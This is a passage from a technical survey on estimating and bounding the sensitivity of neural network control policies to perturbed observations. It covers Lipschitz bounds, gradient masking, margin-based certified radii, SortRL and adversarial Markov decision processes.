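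In a deep network, this slack multiplies from layer to layer. In the table, the product bound is five times the grid value for four layers and more than a thousand times for ten. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a bound of 36 million. Their SeqLip method accounts for how closely the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers align. If each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are unrelated, every activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π, or roughly 100 in total for a five-layer network. The reduction was smaller in real networks. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the bound about sixfold, to 5.5 million, which is still too large to guarantee anything useful about a small perturbation.

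Tighter bounds take more computation. Luo and colleagues describe LipSDP, a method that uses the fact that the slope of an activation function between any two points stays within known limits, such as 0 and 1 for ReLU. It expresses these limits as quadratic constraints on the whole network, then solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to find the smallest bound it can prove from those constraints.

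Other methods cover only a ball around one observation, which lets them ignore parts of the network that are inactive there. Take the one-input network

f(x) = 2·relu(x + 1) + 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1).

The product of the network's layer norms bounds its slope at √3 × √29 ≈ 9.3. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit is always on, the last is always off, and only the middle one can switch. The slope is therefore either 2 or 5, and the bound falls to 5. For x between −0.5 and −0.1, the middle unit is also always off, and the bound falls to 2, which is the exact slope. Fast-Lip, another method in Luo and colleagues' review, sorts units this way layer by layer.

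Recent methods have made local bounds tighter and faster to compute. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) breaks the semidefinite program into smaller parts and obtains strict upper bounds that approach the exact Jacobian norm as the region shrinks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that repeatedly splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one comes close to the exact answer on relatively large models. For small ReLU networks, Jordan and Dimakis's integer program computes the Lipschitz constant exactly in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Networks for control can be small. For example, Barbara and colleagues' pendulum policies had four layers with 32 units each.

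The best evidence for the first premise is a lower and an upper bound on the policy's sensitivity that are close together. In Barbara and colleagues' tests, for example, one kind of Pong network had a lower bound of 4.56 and an upper bound of 5. If the bounds are far apart, the policy is at least as sensitive as the lower bound, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere between the two.

### Which states to test

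Every estimate except a global upper bound depends on the observations used to compute it. These usually come from clean runs, which suit a claim about ordinary operation. A claim about attacks also needs observations from attacked runs, because an attacker may push the system into states that don't occur in clean runs.

Observations from one run are also far from independent. Consecutive frames of Pong are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one game contain much less information than a thousand frames from different games. Even independent samples can easily miss rare sensitive states. If one state in a hundred is highly sensitive, a sample of 100 states has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance.

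The tester then summarizes the ratios. The mean describes a typical state. The maximum matters against an attacker who can wait for the right moment, but it tends to rise as the sample grows, so two maxima are comparable only if the samples are of similar size and kind. A high percentile is more stable than the maximum but ignores the worst states. Reporting all three requires no further measurements.

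### Finite differences between reachable states

Kwak and Hwang object that random noise produces states that never occur. This objection also applies to estimators, because a policy's response to such a state may reflect how the network behaves far from its training data. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, avoided this problem by perturbing the robot's action and letting the simulator compute the resulting observation.

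Pan and colleagues were studying why generative policies do well in robotics. They tested flow policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step, whereas regression policies compute the action directly. One hypothesis was that flow policies can switch more sharply between actions as the observation changes, and they tested this by measuring the policies' Lipschitz constants. All the policies had learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards.

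The procedure in their appendix runs as follows:

1. Pick the 100 "critical" states in the demonstrations where the right action is most ambiguous.
2. In each state, take the expert's action and normalise it, then add Gaussian noise η.
3. Convert the noisy action back to its original units, execute it in the simulator and record the next observation.
4. Give this observation to the policy and normalise the action it outputs.
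5. Divide the distance between this action and the reference action by ‖η‖.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 64 independent draws of noise, keep the largest ratio for the state, and average these maxima over the 100 states.

The estimate takes 6,400 simulator steps and 6,400 runs of the policy, but no gradients, and it works for both images and joint positions. For policies that observe the state directly, the ratio averaged over three network designs was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The ratios were 14.07 and 12.43 on Kitchen, where the robot completes a series of household tasks, and 1.71 and 1.41 on Tool-Hang, which requires precise insertion. With images as input, they were 0.55 and 0.20 on Push-T and 1.65 and 1.37 on Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues concluded that sharper responses do not explain the success of flow policies.

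The results for the individual network designs, with the spread that the paper gives for each, are less tidy.

| Network design | Push-T, regression | Push-T, flow | Kitchen, regression | Kitchen, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-UNet | 0.85 ± 0.58 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 13.47 ± 2.80 | 13.31 ± 4.13 |
| Sudeep-DiT | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 15.37 ± 3.69 | 12.54 ± 5.09 |
| Chi-Transformer | 1.33 ± 1.14 | 0.82 ± 0.26 | 13.37 ± 4.00 | 11.44 ± 4.10 |

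The regression policy has the higher value in every pair, but on Kitchen the differences are small compared with the spread. On Push-T, the architecture matters about as much as the training method. The flow policy built on Chi-Transformer has a higher value there than the regression policy built on Sudeep-DiT. These figures support the claim that flow policies are not sharper than regression policies, but they are weaker evidence that flow policies are smoother.

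The printed formula also divides by the size of the noise in the action instead of the resulting change in the observation, so it doesn't measure the perturbation ratio. Suppose noise of size 0.1 shifts the next observation by 0.02, which changes the policy's action by 0.04. The perturbation ratio is 0.04/0.02 = 2, but the formula gives 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Kitchen's much higher values may therefore come partly from how strongly its observations respond to an action.

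Another difficulty is that step 5 of the printed algorithm uses the expert's action in the original state as the reference, rather than the policy's action at the undisturbed next observation. The distance then includes the policy's imitation error and the ordinary change in action from one step to the next. Neither disappears as the noise shrinks, so the ratio would grow without limit. The main text describes finite differences of the policy itself, so the mistake may be in the write-up and not in the code. Comparing the policy's actions at the two next observations, and dividing by the distance between those observations, would avoid the problem.

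Even with that correction, the result is a lower bound that covers only the directions in which a single action can push the system. It helps predict whether a robot will recover from its own small errors, but it is of little use for judging robustness to an attacker who edits the camera image.

### When gradients hide the maximum

The Jacobian norm and gradient ascent both rely on gradients, which can be useless even when a harmful perturbation is nearby. This is called gradient masking, and its simplest cause is saturation. Suppose a pendulum policy computes a number z and applies a torque of 2·tanh(z). At z = 10, tanh(z) is about 4 billionths less than 1. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, so the computed derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh² z, is exactly zero.

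If z = 100x for some input x, lowering x from 0.1 to −0.1 changes z from 10 to −10 and reverses the torque from 2 to −2, so the ratio for that step is 4/0.2 = 20. The Jacobian norm at x = 0.1 is nevertheless zero, and gradient ascent from a small initial perturbation never moves.

Restarting from random points in the ball solves the problem when there are few inputs, because some start near the changeover, where the gradient is large. It usually fails with 28,224 inputs. If z depends on one direction in image space, a random point in an ℓ2 ball typically moves z only about 1/168 as far as the worst point, so nearly every restart lands on the same plateau. It is better to search on z, before the tanh, and then compute the ratio for the actual torque at the perturbation found.

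An early dispute over the CLEVER robustness score concerned this weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the score for image classifiers. CLEVER estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the classification. It divides the gap between two classes' scores by an estimate of that gap's local Lipschitz constant. To estimate the constant, the method samples batches of random points in the ball, computes the length of the gap's gradient at each point and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as its estimate of the true maximum.

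The approach improves on random perturbations because the gradient gives the worst direction at every sampled point. The approach also extrapolates beyond the largest value in the sample. But the extrapolation can only reflect regions like those sampled, and random points in a high-dimensional ball rarely lie far along any particular direction.

Within months, Goodfellow (2018) replied with a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER therefore rates it as highly robust, as if the network were constant. The theory behind CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase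 lacks, but Goodfellow showed that CLEVER still fails when very steep ramps replace the jumps and the assumption holds. Saturated units can have the same effect by accident, and the score does not reveal when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They said that they measure the scores before the final softmax, which avoids saturation there, and that they sample many points. For layers such as the staircase, they proposed running the real layer forwards but treating it as if it left its input unchanged when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer classifier with two masking layers, one that cut the image from 8 to 3 bits per colour and one that applied JPEG compression. The average CLEVER score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 and 0.115 respectively, whereas it would have risen if masking had inflated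 it.

This handles a masking layer that the tester knows about, a case Goodfellow had already conceded might be manageable. It doesn't help with unnoticed saturation inside the network, and the result is still an estimate, not a bound. Masked gradients were common at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on them.

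The training method can also cause masking, even without an added layer. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network chose a label, at random half the time to explore, and received a reward of 1 if the label was right and 0 if not. They compared these classifiers with ordinary supervised ones of the same design.

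On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, projected gradient descent reduced the supervised classifier's accuracy from 91 to 5 per cent, but the reinforcement-trained classifier still answered 56 per cent correctly. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared under other attacks. A stronger gradient attack that adapts its step size left the reinforcement-trained classifier with 16.7 per cent accuracy and the supervised one with 15.4 per cent. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left them with 12.0 and 11.6 per cent. Perturbations computed on the supervised classifier reduced the reinforcement-trained one's accuracy to 8 per cent, so harmful perturbations did exist and projected gradient descent had failed to find them.

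Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. During an attack on the supervised classifier, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the reinforcement-trained classifier, the cosine similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one. Its gradients were also about a sixth as long. Before the attack, however, the average gradient lengths were almost the same (1.95 and 2.16), so measuring the Jacobian only at clean images would have shown little difference between the two classifiers.

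These models classified single images rather than controlling a system, so the experiment doesn't show that game-playing or robot policies mask their gradients in the same way. It does show that a gradient search can miss most of a network's vulnerability, even when nobody designed the network to resist that search. Adding adversarial training gave more durable gains. Accuracy under the stronger gradient attack was then 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a supervised classifier that also had adversarial training.

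*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018) lists warning signs of masking, including random sampling that succeeds where a gradient attack fails and a larger budget that does not make the attack more successful. The same checks work for ratios. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so its largest ratio cannot be lower, and a search that finds a lower value has missed the maximum. Perturbations computed on a second policy provide another check, as they did for Zou and colleagues. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and seeks a metric for it, so that testers would not have to design a special attack for every suspicious network. Passing such checks makes a low ratio more credible, but only a certified upper bound rules out a higher one.

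### What a reported ratio must state

Published ratios often measure different things under similar names. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes a sensitivity score for robot policies that generate actions from random noise. The score is the squared change in the action divided by the squared size of a disturbance to that noise, with the observation held fixed. This suits the paper's purpose of deciding how many actions the robot can carry out before it consults the policy again, but a low score doesn't show that the policy is robust to false observations. Because of the squares, a score of 0.25 corresponds to an ordinary ratio of 0.5.

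To let someone else reproduce a ratio and compare it with others, a report must state:

- which input the tester disturbed, and whether the denominator is the change in that input or in something else;
- which output the numerator measures, such as the torque, the action scores or the probabilities, and at what point in the network;
- the norms, the units and any normalisation of inputs and outputs;
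- the budget, and whether the ratio is for a fixed step size or the largest up to the budget;
- the estimator, with its numbers of directions, steps and restarts, and the numerical precision;
- the source and number of the states, and whether the result is a mean, a percentile or a maximum;
- the number of separately trained policies and the spread between them;
- whether the result is an empirical lower bound, a statistical estimate or a certified upper bound.

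An estimate for a pendulum policy can be reported in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We searched for the largest ratio of the change in torque (newton metres) to the ℓ2 change in the unnormalised observation, for changes of up to 0.1 in the observation. We used gradient ascent in double precision, with 50 steps from each of 20 random starts, at 1,000 states from 200 clean runs. The ratio had a median of 0.8, a 99th percentile of 6.1 and a maximum of 9.4. Across five training seeds, the maximum ranged from 7.9 to 12.2. The certified upper bound was 31." The true maximum for the main policy therefore lies between 9.4 and 31.

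## Discrete actions: sensitivity and the margin between actions

A Pong policy takes the action with the highest score, so a perturbation changes the paddle's command only if it changes which score is highest. That depends on how fast the scores change with the input and on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Even an exact perturbation ratio for the scores is therefore not enough to determine whether an attacker can change the command. The second premise, that a small change in the output leaves the action nearly the same, does not account for the margin.

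### How far an observation can move before the action changes

Suppose that the margin at observation s is m and that the vector of scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L. A rival action can overtake the top one only if the gap between them shrinks by at least m. The smallest change in the score vector that achieves this lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2. Its length is √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖, so the action cannot change as long as

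‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this guarantee for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and the same argument applies to any policy that takes the top-scoring action.

Suppose an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most Lε. In the worst case, the top score falls by Lε and a rival's rises by Lε, so the margin m shrinks by 2Lε. The action therefore stays the same while ε < m/(2L). *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the general bound m/(2^(1−1/p)·L) for a network with Lipschitz constant L under the ℓp norm, and this bound and the previous one are both cases of it.

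The robust radius is the radius of the largest ball around s in which the chosen action does not change. The formulas give a lower limit on it, and once L is known, computing that limit takes a single run of the network. The value used for L must be an upper bound, because an empirical lower bound can make the computed radius too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that stopping power iteration early has this effect, because it approaches the norm from below. They also describe a certification program whose flaws led it to rate 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits as robust to perturbations of size 1.58, although attacks found far more adversarial examples within that distance than the rating allowed.

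### When the less sensitive policy is easier to flip

Suppose a steep policy and a gentle policy each choose between "up" and "down". The steep policy has L = 10 and a margin of 14.1 at some observation, which guarantees a radius of 14.1/(1.414 × 10), or about 1. The gentle policy has L = 1 and a margin of 0.0141, which guarantees a radius of only 0.01. Its guaranteed radius is a hundredth as large, despite a tenth of the sensitivity, because its margin is a thousandth as large.

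This comparison alone does not prove that the gentle policy is easier to flip, because a guarantee is only a lower limit on the true radius, which could be much larger. We can settle the question with a linear example, where x is how far the observation has moved in one particular direction and the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Score for "up" | Score for "down" | Gap | Action changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
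| Steep | 7.05 + 7.07x | −7.05 − 7.07x | 14.1 + 14.14x | x ≈ −1 |
| Gentle | 0.00705 + 0.707x | −0.00705 − 0.707x | 0.0141 + 1.414x | x ≈ −0.01 |

The steep policy's Lipschitz constant is √(7.07² + 7.07²) = 10, and the gentle policy's is 1. In both policies, the actions tie at exactly the perturbation size that the formula gives as the limit. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can change the gentle policy's action but not the steep policy's. A better estimator of sensitivity would not change this result, because the derivative, the largest ratio and the global Lipschitz constant are equal in a linear policy.

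The Lipschitz constant can also overstate how easily a perturbation changes the action. If the scores are 7.05 + 7.07x and −7.05 + 7.07x, the constant is still 10, but the scores rise and fall together, so the gap stays at 14.1 and no perturbation changes the action. Similar behavior is likely in a DQN, whose scores estimate future reward. When the ball is about to get past the paddle, the expected reward falls for every action, and much of the change in the scores is common to all of them. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* makes the general point that a large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a policy fragile.

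It is therefore better to measure the sensitivity of the gap between two actions' scores than that of the whole score vector. CLEVER estimates the gap's Lipschitz constant. Replacing the estimate with an upper bound gives a guaranteed radius within which a given rival action cannot overtake the chosen one, and the policy's choice cannot change within the smallest of these radii. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a version of this bound for networks whose last layer is linear. If w₁ and w₂ are the last-layer weights for two actions and the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L′, the gap changes by at most L′‖w₁ − w₂‖ per unit of perturbation, so any part the two weight vectors share does not add to the bound.

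Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose such guarantees are for an ordinarily trained image classifier, splitting the slack into three factors. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Using a global constant instead of a local one contributed a further factor of 1.13. The smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius based on the local constant. Together the factors come to about 80. They are estimates, since the true constants were unknown, but nearly all the slack came from the Lipschitz bound and little from the margin argument.

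A large margin is no more reliable a sign of robustness than a low ratio. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one small photograph for two classifiers. For ResNet-56, a standard image network, the margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the answer is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24, more than three times as far, even though this radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

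Within a single network, the margin can still help rank inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports correlations of up to 0.86 between the margin and the distance to the nearest input with a different label, for image classifiers trained to resist attack. A tester could use the margin to choose which frames of a game to test with a full attack. In Pong, the tester should first group the actions by their effect. Two of the six actions may both move the paddle up and have almost equal scores, so the margin between them can be close to zero even when a small perturbation would not change how the paddle moves.

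### Changing the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of the gentle policy's scores by 1,000 raises its Lipschitz constant from 1 to 1,000 and its margin from 0.0141 to 14.1. The order of the scores stays the same at every input, so the policy still flips at a distance of 0.01. Its margin now equals the steep policy's, and its ratio has risen from a tenth of the steep policy's to a hundred times it.

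Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1, the same decisions and the same robustness to attack. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore evidence of robustness only if the margin is also reported. The scale of the scores can also change unintentionally. If a success in a game is worth 1,000 points instead of 1, the correct DQN scores are 1,000 times larger, and so is their sensitivity.

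Limiting L during training still matters, because the training loss depends on the scale of the scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the correct answer's probability rises, and a high probability requires a large gap between scores. If the network cannot make its scores steeper, it can widen the gap at a training example only by moving the point where its answer changes further from that example. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) therefore describe in *LiST* how a low limit on L during training favours robustness but somewhat reduces accuracy. They also show that dividing a finished network's scores by a constant does not change its guaranteed radius.

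The ratio of sensitivity to margin does not change when the action scores are rescaled. A report on a greedy policy should give this ratio, or the perturbation radius it implies, at each tested state, because averages over a game would hide the few states with tiny margins.

### Sampled actions and temperature

A stochastic policy draws its action from the softmax probabilities, so the scale of the scores affects its behaviour. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 makes the policy almost greedy. Designers often control the scale by dividing every score by a temperature T before applying softmax. Raising T evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the top action.

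Softmax with temperature T is 1/(2T)-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. Nair's result that softmax is ½-Lipschitz is the case T = 1. In the Jacobian of softmax, the absolute values in the row for an action with probability p add up to 2p(1 − p)/T, which is at most 1/(2T), reached at p = ½. The largest row sum is the ℓ∞ operator norm of the matrix and, because the matrix is symmetric, also its ℓ1 operator norm. An interpolation inequality extends the bound to the other ℓp norms.

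Lowering the temperature raises the worst-case sensitivity, but it does not raise sensitivity everywhere. With two actions, the preferred action's probability p changes by p(1 − p)/T per unit change in the gap.

| Temperature | Change per unit of gap, at a tie | Change per unit of gap, at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.0013 |

At a temperature of 4, the policy is mildly sensitive almost everywhere, while at 0.25 it is very sensitive near a tie and hardly sensitive elsewhere. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy, so it doesn't respond to small changes away from a tie but jumps from one action to another at a tie. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce the average ratio over visited states while raising the worst ratio.

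Nair checked the limit on the standard tasks CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and LunarLander, where a spacecraft with four possible actions has to land. He collected 25,000 states with a PPO agent (proximal policy optimisation, a common training method), added small random changes to the action scores, and divided the change in the probabilities by the change in the scores. This ratio grew in proportion to 1/(2T), where T is the temperature. For CartPole at a temperature of 0.25, where the limit is 2, he measured 1.9996.

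The agreement is excellent, but it tests the softmax function and not the robustness of trained policies. Nair initialised the agent's network randomly, and an untrained network tends to give all actions similar scores, which makes softmax most sensitive. He also perturbed the scores directly, so the experiment does not measure how strongly the scores respond to the observation.

If the scores have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L with respect to the input, a softmax policy with temperature T has a constant of at most L/(2T). With L = 1, T = 0.25 and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the vector of probabilities moves by at most 0.2, and if there are only two actions, neither probability moves by more than 0.14. A softmax policy generally has no robust radius in the strict sense, because even a tiny perturbation can shift the probabilities slightly. The shift is gradual, however, whereas a greedy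 policy can switch completely at a tie. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives a robustness bound for softmax policies and for normally distributed actions. It proves that deleting weights from a network can never worsen the bound based on the layers' norms, although the true local sensitivity may go up or down.

### SortRL: training a policy for its margin

The margin guarantee was well established for image classifiers before anyone built a reinforcement learning method around it. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, did so with SortRL, which they first released in 2023. They measure the robust radius in the ℓ∞ norm and look for a policy that earns a high return and has a radius of at least ε at every state. Such a policy loses nothing to an observation attack with budget ε, since the attack never changes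 an action. (Guarantees on total reward that tolerate some changed actions are a later subject.)

SortRL uses a network whose scores have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction, so the guaranteed radius is half the margin. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design, called SortNet, and showed why ordinary layers do badly under this norm. A unit that computes a logical OR, for example, must respond when any one of its d inputs switches on. To keep the constant at 1, the absolute values of its weights can add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/d. The paper proves that, for functions of this type, there are data sets on which networks of ordinary layers cannot guarantee a radius above 1/(2d) (0.005 for 100 inputs), while some other function with the same Lipschitz constant guarantees 0.5.

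Taking the largest input solves the OR problem without any such dilution, and sorting generalises this. Each SortNet unit adds a learned offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum with fixed weights. In SortRL the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on, each 0.3 times the last. If the values after the offsets are 0.2 and −0.5, the unit outputs 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.392. Pushing both values 0.1 further from zero raises the output to 0.483, a change of 0.091. The output can never change by more than the largest change in any input, because the weights add up to at most 1 and the other steps never enlarge that change. Sorting is slow, so training uses a random estimate instead. It drops each absolute value with probability 0.3 and outputs the largest one left, which on average gives the same weighted sum.

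Such a network is hard to train by reinforcement learning. Its units produce only non-negative values, which build up from layer to layer unless training subtracts their average. That average keeps shifting as the agent's behaviour changes. Nie and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary policy first, recorded its actions in 50,000 states for simple control tasks or 100,000 for video games, and trained the SortRL network to imitate those actions.

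The loss has two parts. The first is a cross-entropy term that rewards agreement with the teacher. It multiplies the scores by a learned factor, because the network cannot enlarge them itself, and this does not change which action scores highest. The second is a hinge loss that increases the margin where the network already agrees with the teacher but the margin is below a threshold, which was 2ε for control tasks and 2.2ε for games. Training gives most weight to imitation at first and shifts towards the margin later. The margin has to be balanced against imitation because a policy that always took the same action would have an unlimited radius but no skill.

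On four Atari games, they attacked each policy at every frame with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table compares SortRL with its DQN teacher and with RADIAL, an earlier method that trains against computed bounds on the effect of an attack. The returns under attack are for an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, or about 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | RADIAL-DQN, clean | RADIAL-DQN, attacked | SortRL, clean | SortRL, attacked |
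|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 44,495 | 23,820 | 43,697 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 1,324 | 1,318 |

SortRL kept nearly all of its return in every game. Against larger budgets it was usually the best method. In Freeway at 20/255 it scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for the next-best method, a version of RADIAL that raises the attack strength in stages. In RoadRunner at 10/255, that version of RADIAL scored higher, with 37,865 to SortRL's 35,297.

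They also measured the share of actions that provably could not change within a perturbation budget of 1/255. For SortRL, it was between 99.69 and 100 per cent. A share measured at one budget does not carry over to a larger one. In Pong, SA-DQN, the robust training method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, had a share of 100 per cent at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255. WocaR-DQN, which trains against an estimate of the worst-case return, had a share of only 59 per cent but still won every point under attack at both 1/255 and 3/255. Evidently, many of the actions without this guarantee either did not change under attack or could change without harm.

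SortRL's proof that the radius is at least half the margin covers only the sorting layers. For the games, Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers and used a separate bounding method to control them. Their formula for the certified share still uses only the margin, so the proof alone does not justify those certificates. At 5/255, the evidence is that particular attacks failed, not a certificate.

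A policy's actions can be stable under attack and still be poor. In Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, SortRL scored 9.1 on its training levels at every attack budget up to 40/255. On new levels it often failed, scoring only about 4.7 at every budget.

The upper bound on SortRL's Lipschitz constant is 1 before, during and after training. This fixed bound is the feature of SortRL most relevant to the argument from low ratios to robustness, because training for robustness widens the margin between actions, which comparing Lipschitz bounds would not show.

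Later work still targets the margin or the radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) starts from a certified radius for a whole run, breaks it down into a local radius for each choice of action and trains DQN-style policies to enlarge it. Barbara and colleagues compared several Lipschitz-bounded layers on Pong. The approach does not yet extend easily to transformer policies, because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

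## From a changed action to a lost reward

Policies with continuous actions rarely have a robust radius, because almost any change in the observation changes the torque slightly. For these policies, inferring robustness from a low ratio relies on the third premise, that a small change in the action reduces the reward only slightly. Whether this premise holds depends on the task as well as the policy.

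### A decision process with an adversary

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards R, discount factor γ and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. To model observation attacks, Zhang and colleagues add an adversary ν that replaces the observed state s with a false state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary knows the policy, and its choice depends only on the current state.

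Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the most harmful adversary. Ṽ satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Only the action probabilities depend on the false state ŝ. Because of the term Ṽ(s′), the adversary considers where an action leads as well as its immediate reward. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for Ṽ multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time, so a computer can calculate the worst case as precisely as needed for a small task with known rules.

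Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S1, S2 and S3. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it from S1 to S2, S2 to S3 or S3 to S1. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The paper's list of transitions differs in places, but its values follow from these rules. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the rewarded action has a value of 100 in every state. If the adversary may show the agent any state, it can show S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3. The agent then always takes the unrewarded action and earns nothing.

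A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without an attack, because a false state doesn't change its probabilities. A policy that always stays is also unaffected by the attack, and earns 100 from S2 or S3 and nothing from S1. No policy in the example is best in every state under attack, because only a policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from S2 and S3, and the coin toss does better from S1.

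### A bound on the lost value

Theorem 5 in the same paper limits the damage for policies between these extremes. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all false states ŝ in B(s). Then, for every s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy that acts in s as the original would in ν(s). It then applies a general result on how far the values of two policies can differ.

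For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution, the theorem connects the perturbation ratio to reward. Suppose the standard deviation σ is fixed and the mean action has a Lipschitz constant of L in the norm that defines the budget ε. The connection takes three steps:

1. A perturbation within the budget shifts the mean by at most Lε.
2. The KL divergence between two such distributions whose means differ by d is d²/(2σ²).
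3. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is d/(2σ).

Hence D ≤ Lε/(2σ), and the lost value is at most αLε/(2σ). Halving the Lipschitz constant halves this limit. The third step loosens the bound only slightly, because the exact distance for a small shift is about 0.40d/σ, compared with 0.50d/σ in the bound.

The constant α, however, is enormous. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802, while no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Once D passes 100/19,802, or about 0.005, the theorem allows the attacker to take everything. (The proof appears to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Restoring it makes α 20,000, which changes nothing here.)

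To stay below that threshold, Lε must be less than about 0.01σ, so the attacker can shift the mean action by no more than about a hundredth of the action's random spread. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.075, L has to be below about 0.07, and a policy that responds so weakly to its observations could hardly control a robot.

It would be natural to blame a careless proof, but most of the slack has another source. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until its first wrong action and 0 from then on. Without an attack it never errs, and under attack it errs with probability D at each step. Its expected loss is

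D / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − D))].

The loss cannot be larger than this in any task with rewards between 0 and 1, because at each step the attacked run departs from the clean one with probability at most D, and until then the two earn the same rewards. The loss is much smaller in the three-state example, where a wrong action forfeits only one step's reward. If a policy there takes the right action with probability ½ + D/2, the adversary can lower this to ½ − D/2, and the loss is 100D.

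| D | Limit from Theorem 5 | Loss if one wrong action ends all reward | Loss in the three-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 99.0 | 33.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | none below 100 | 84.0 | 5.0 |

For small distances, the theorem's bound on lost reward is about twice the actual loss in the worst-case task. In the three-state example, the bound is 198 times the actual loss. Because α depends on the task only through its discount and largest reward, the bound has to cover both tasks. A much tighter guarantee therefore needs more information about the task, which measurements of the policy alone cannot provide.

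### Policies without randomness

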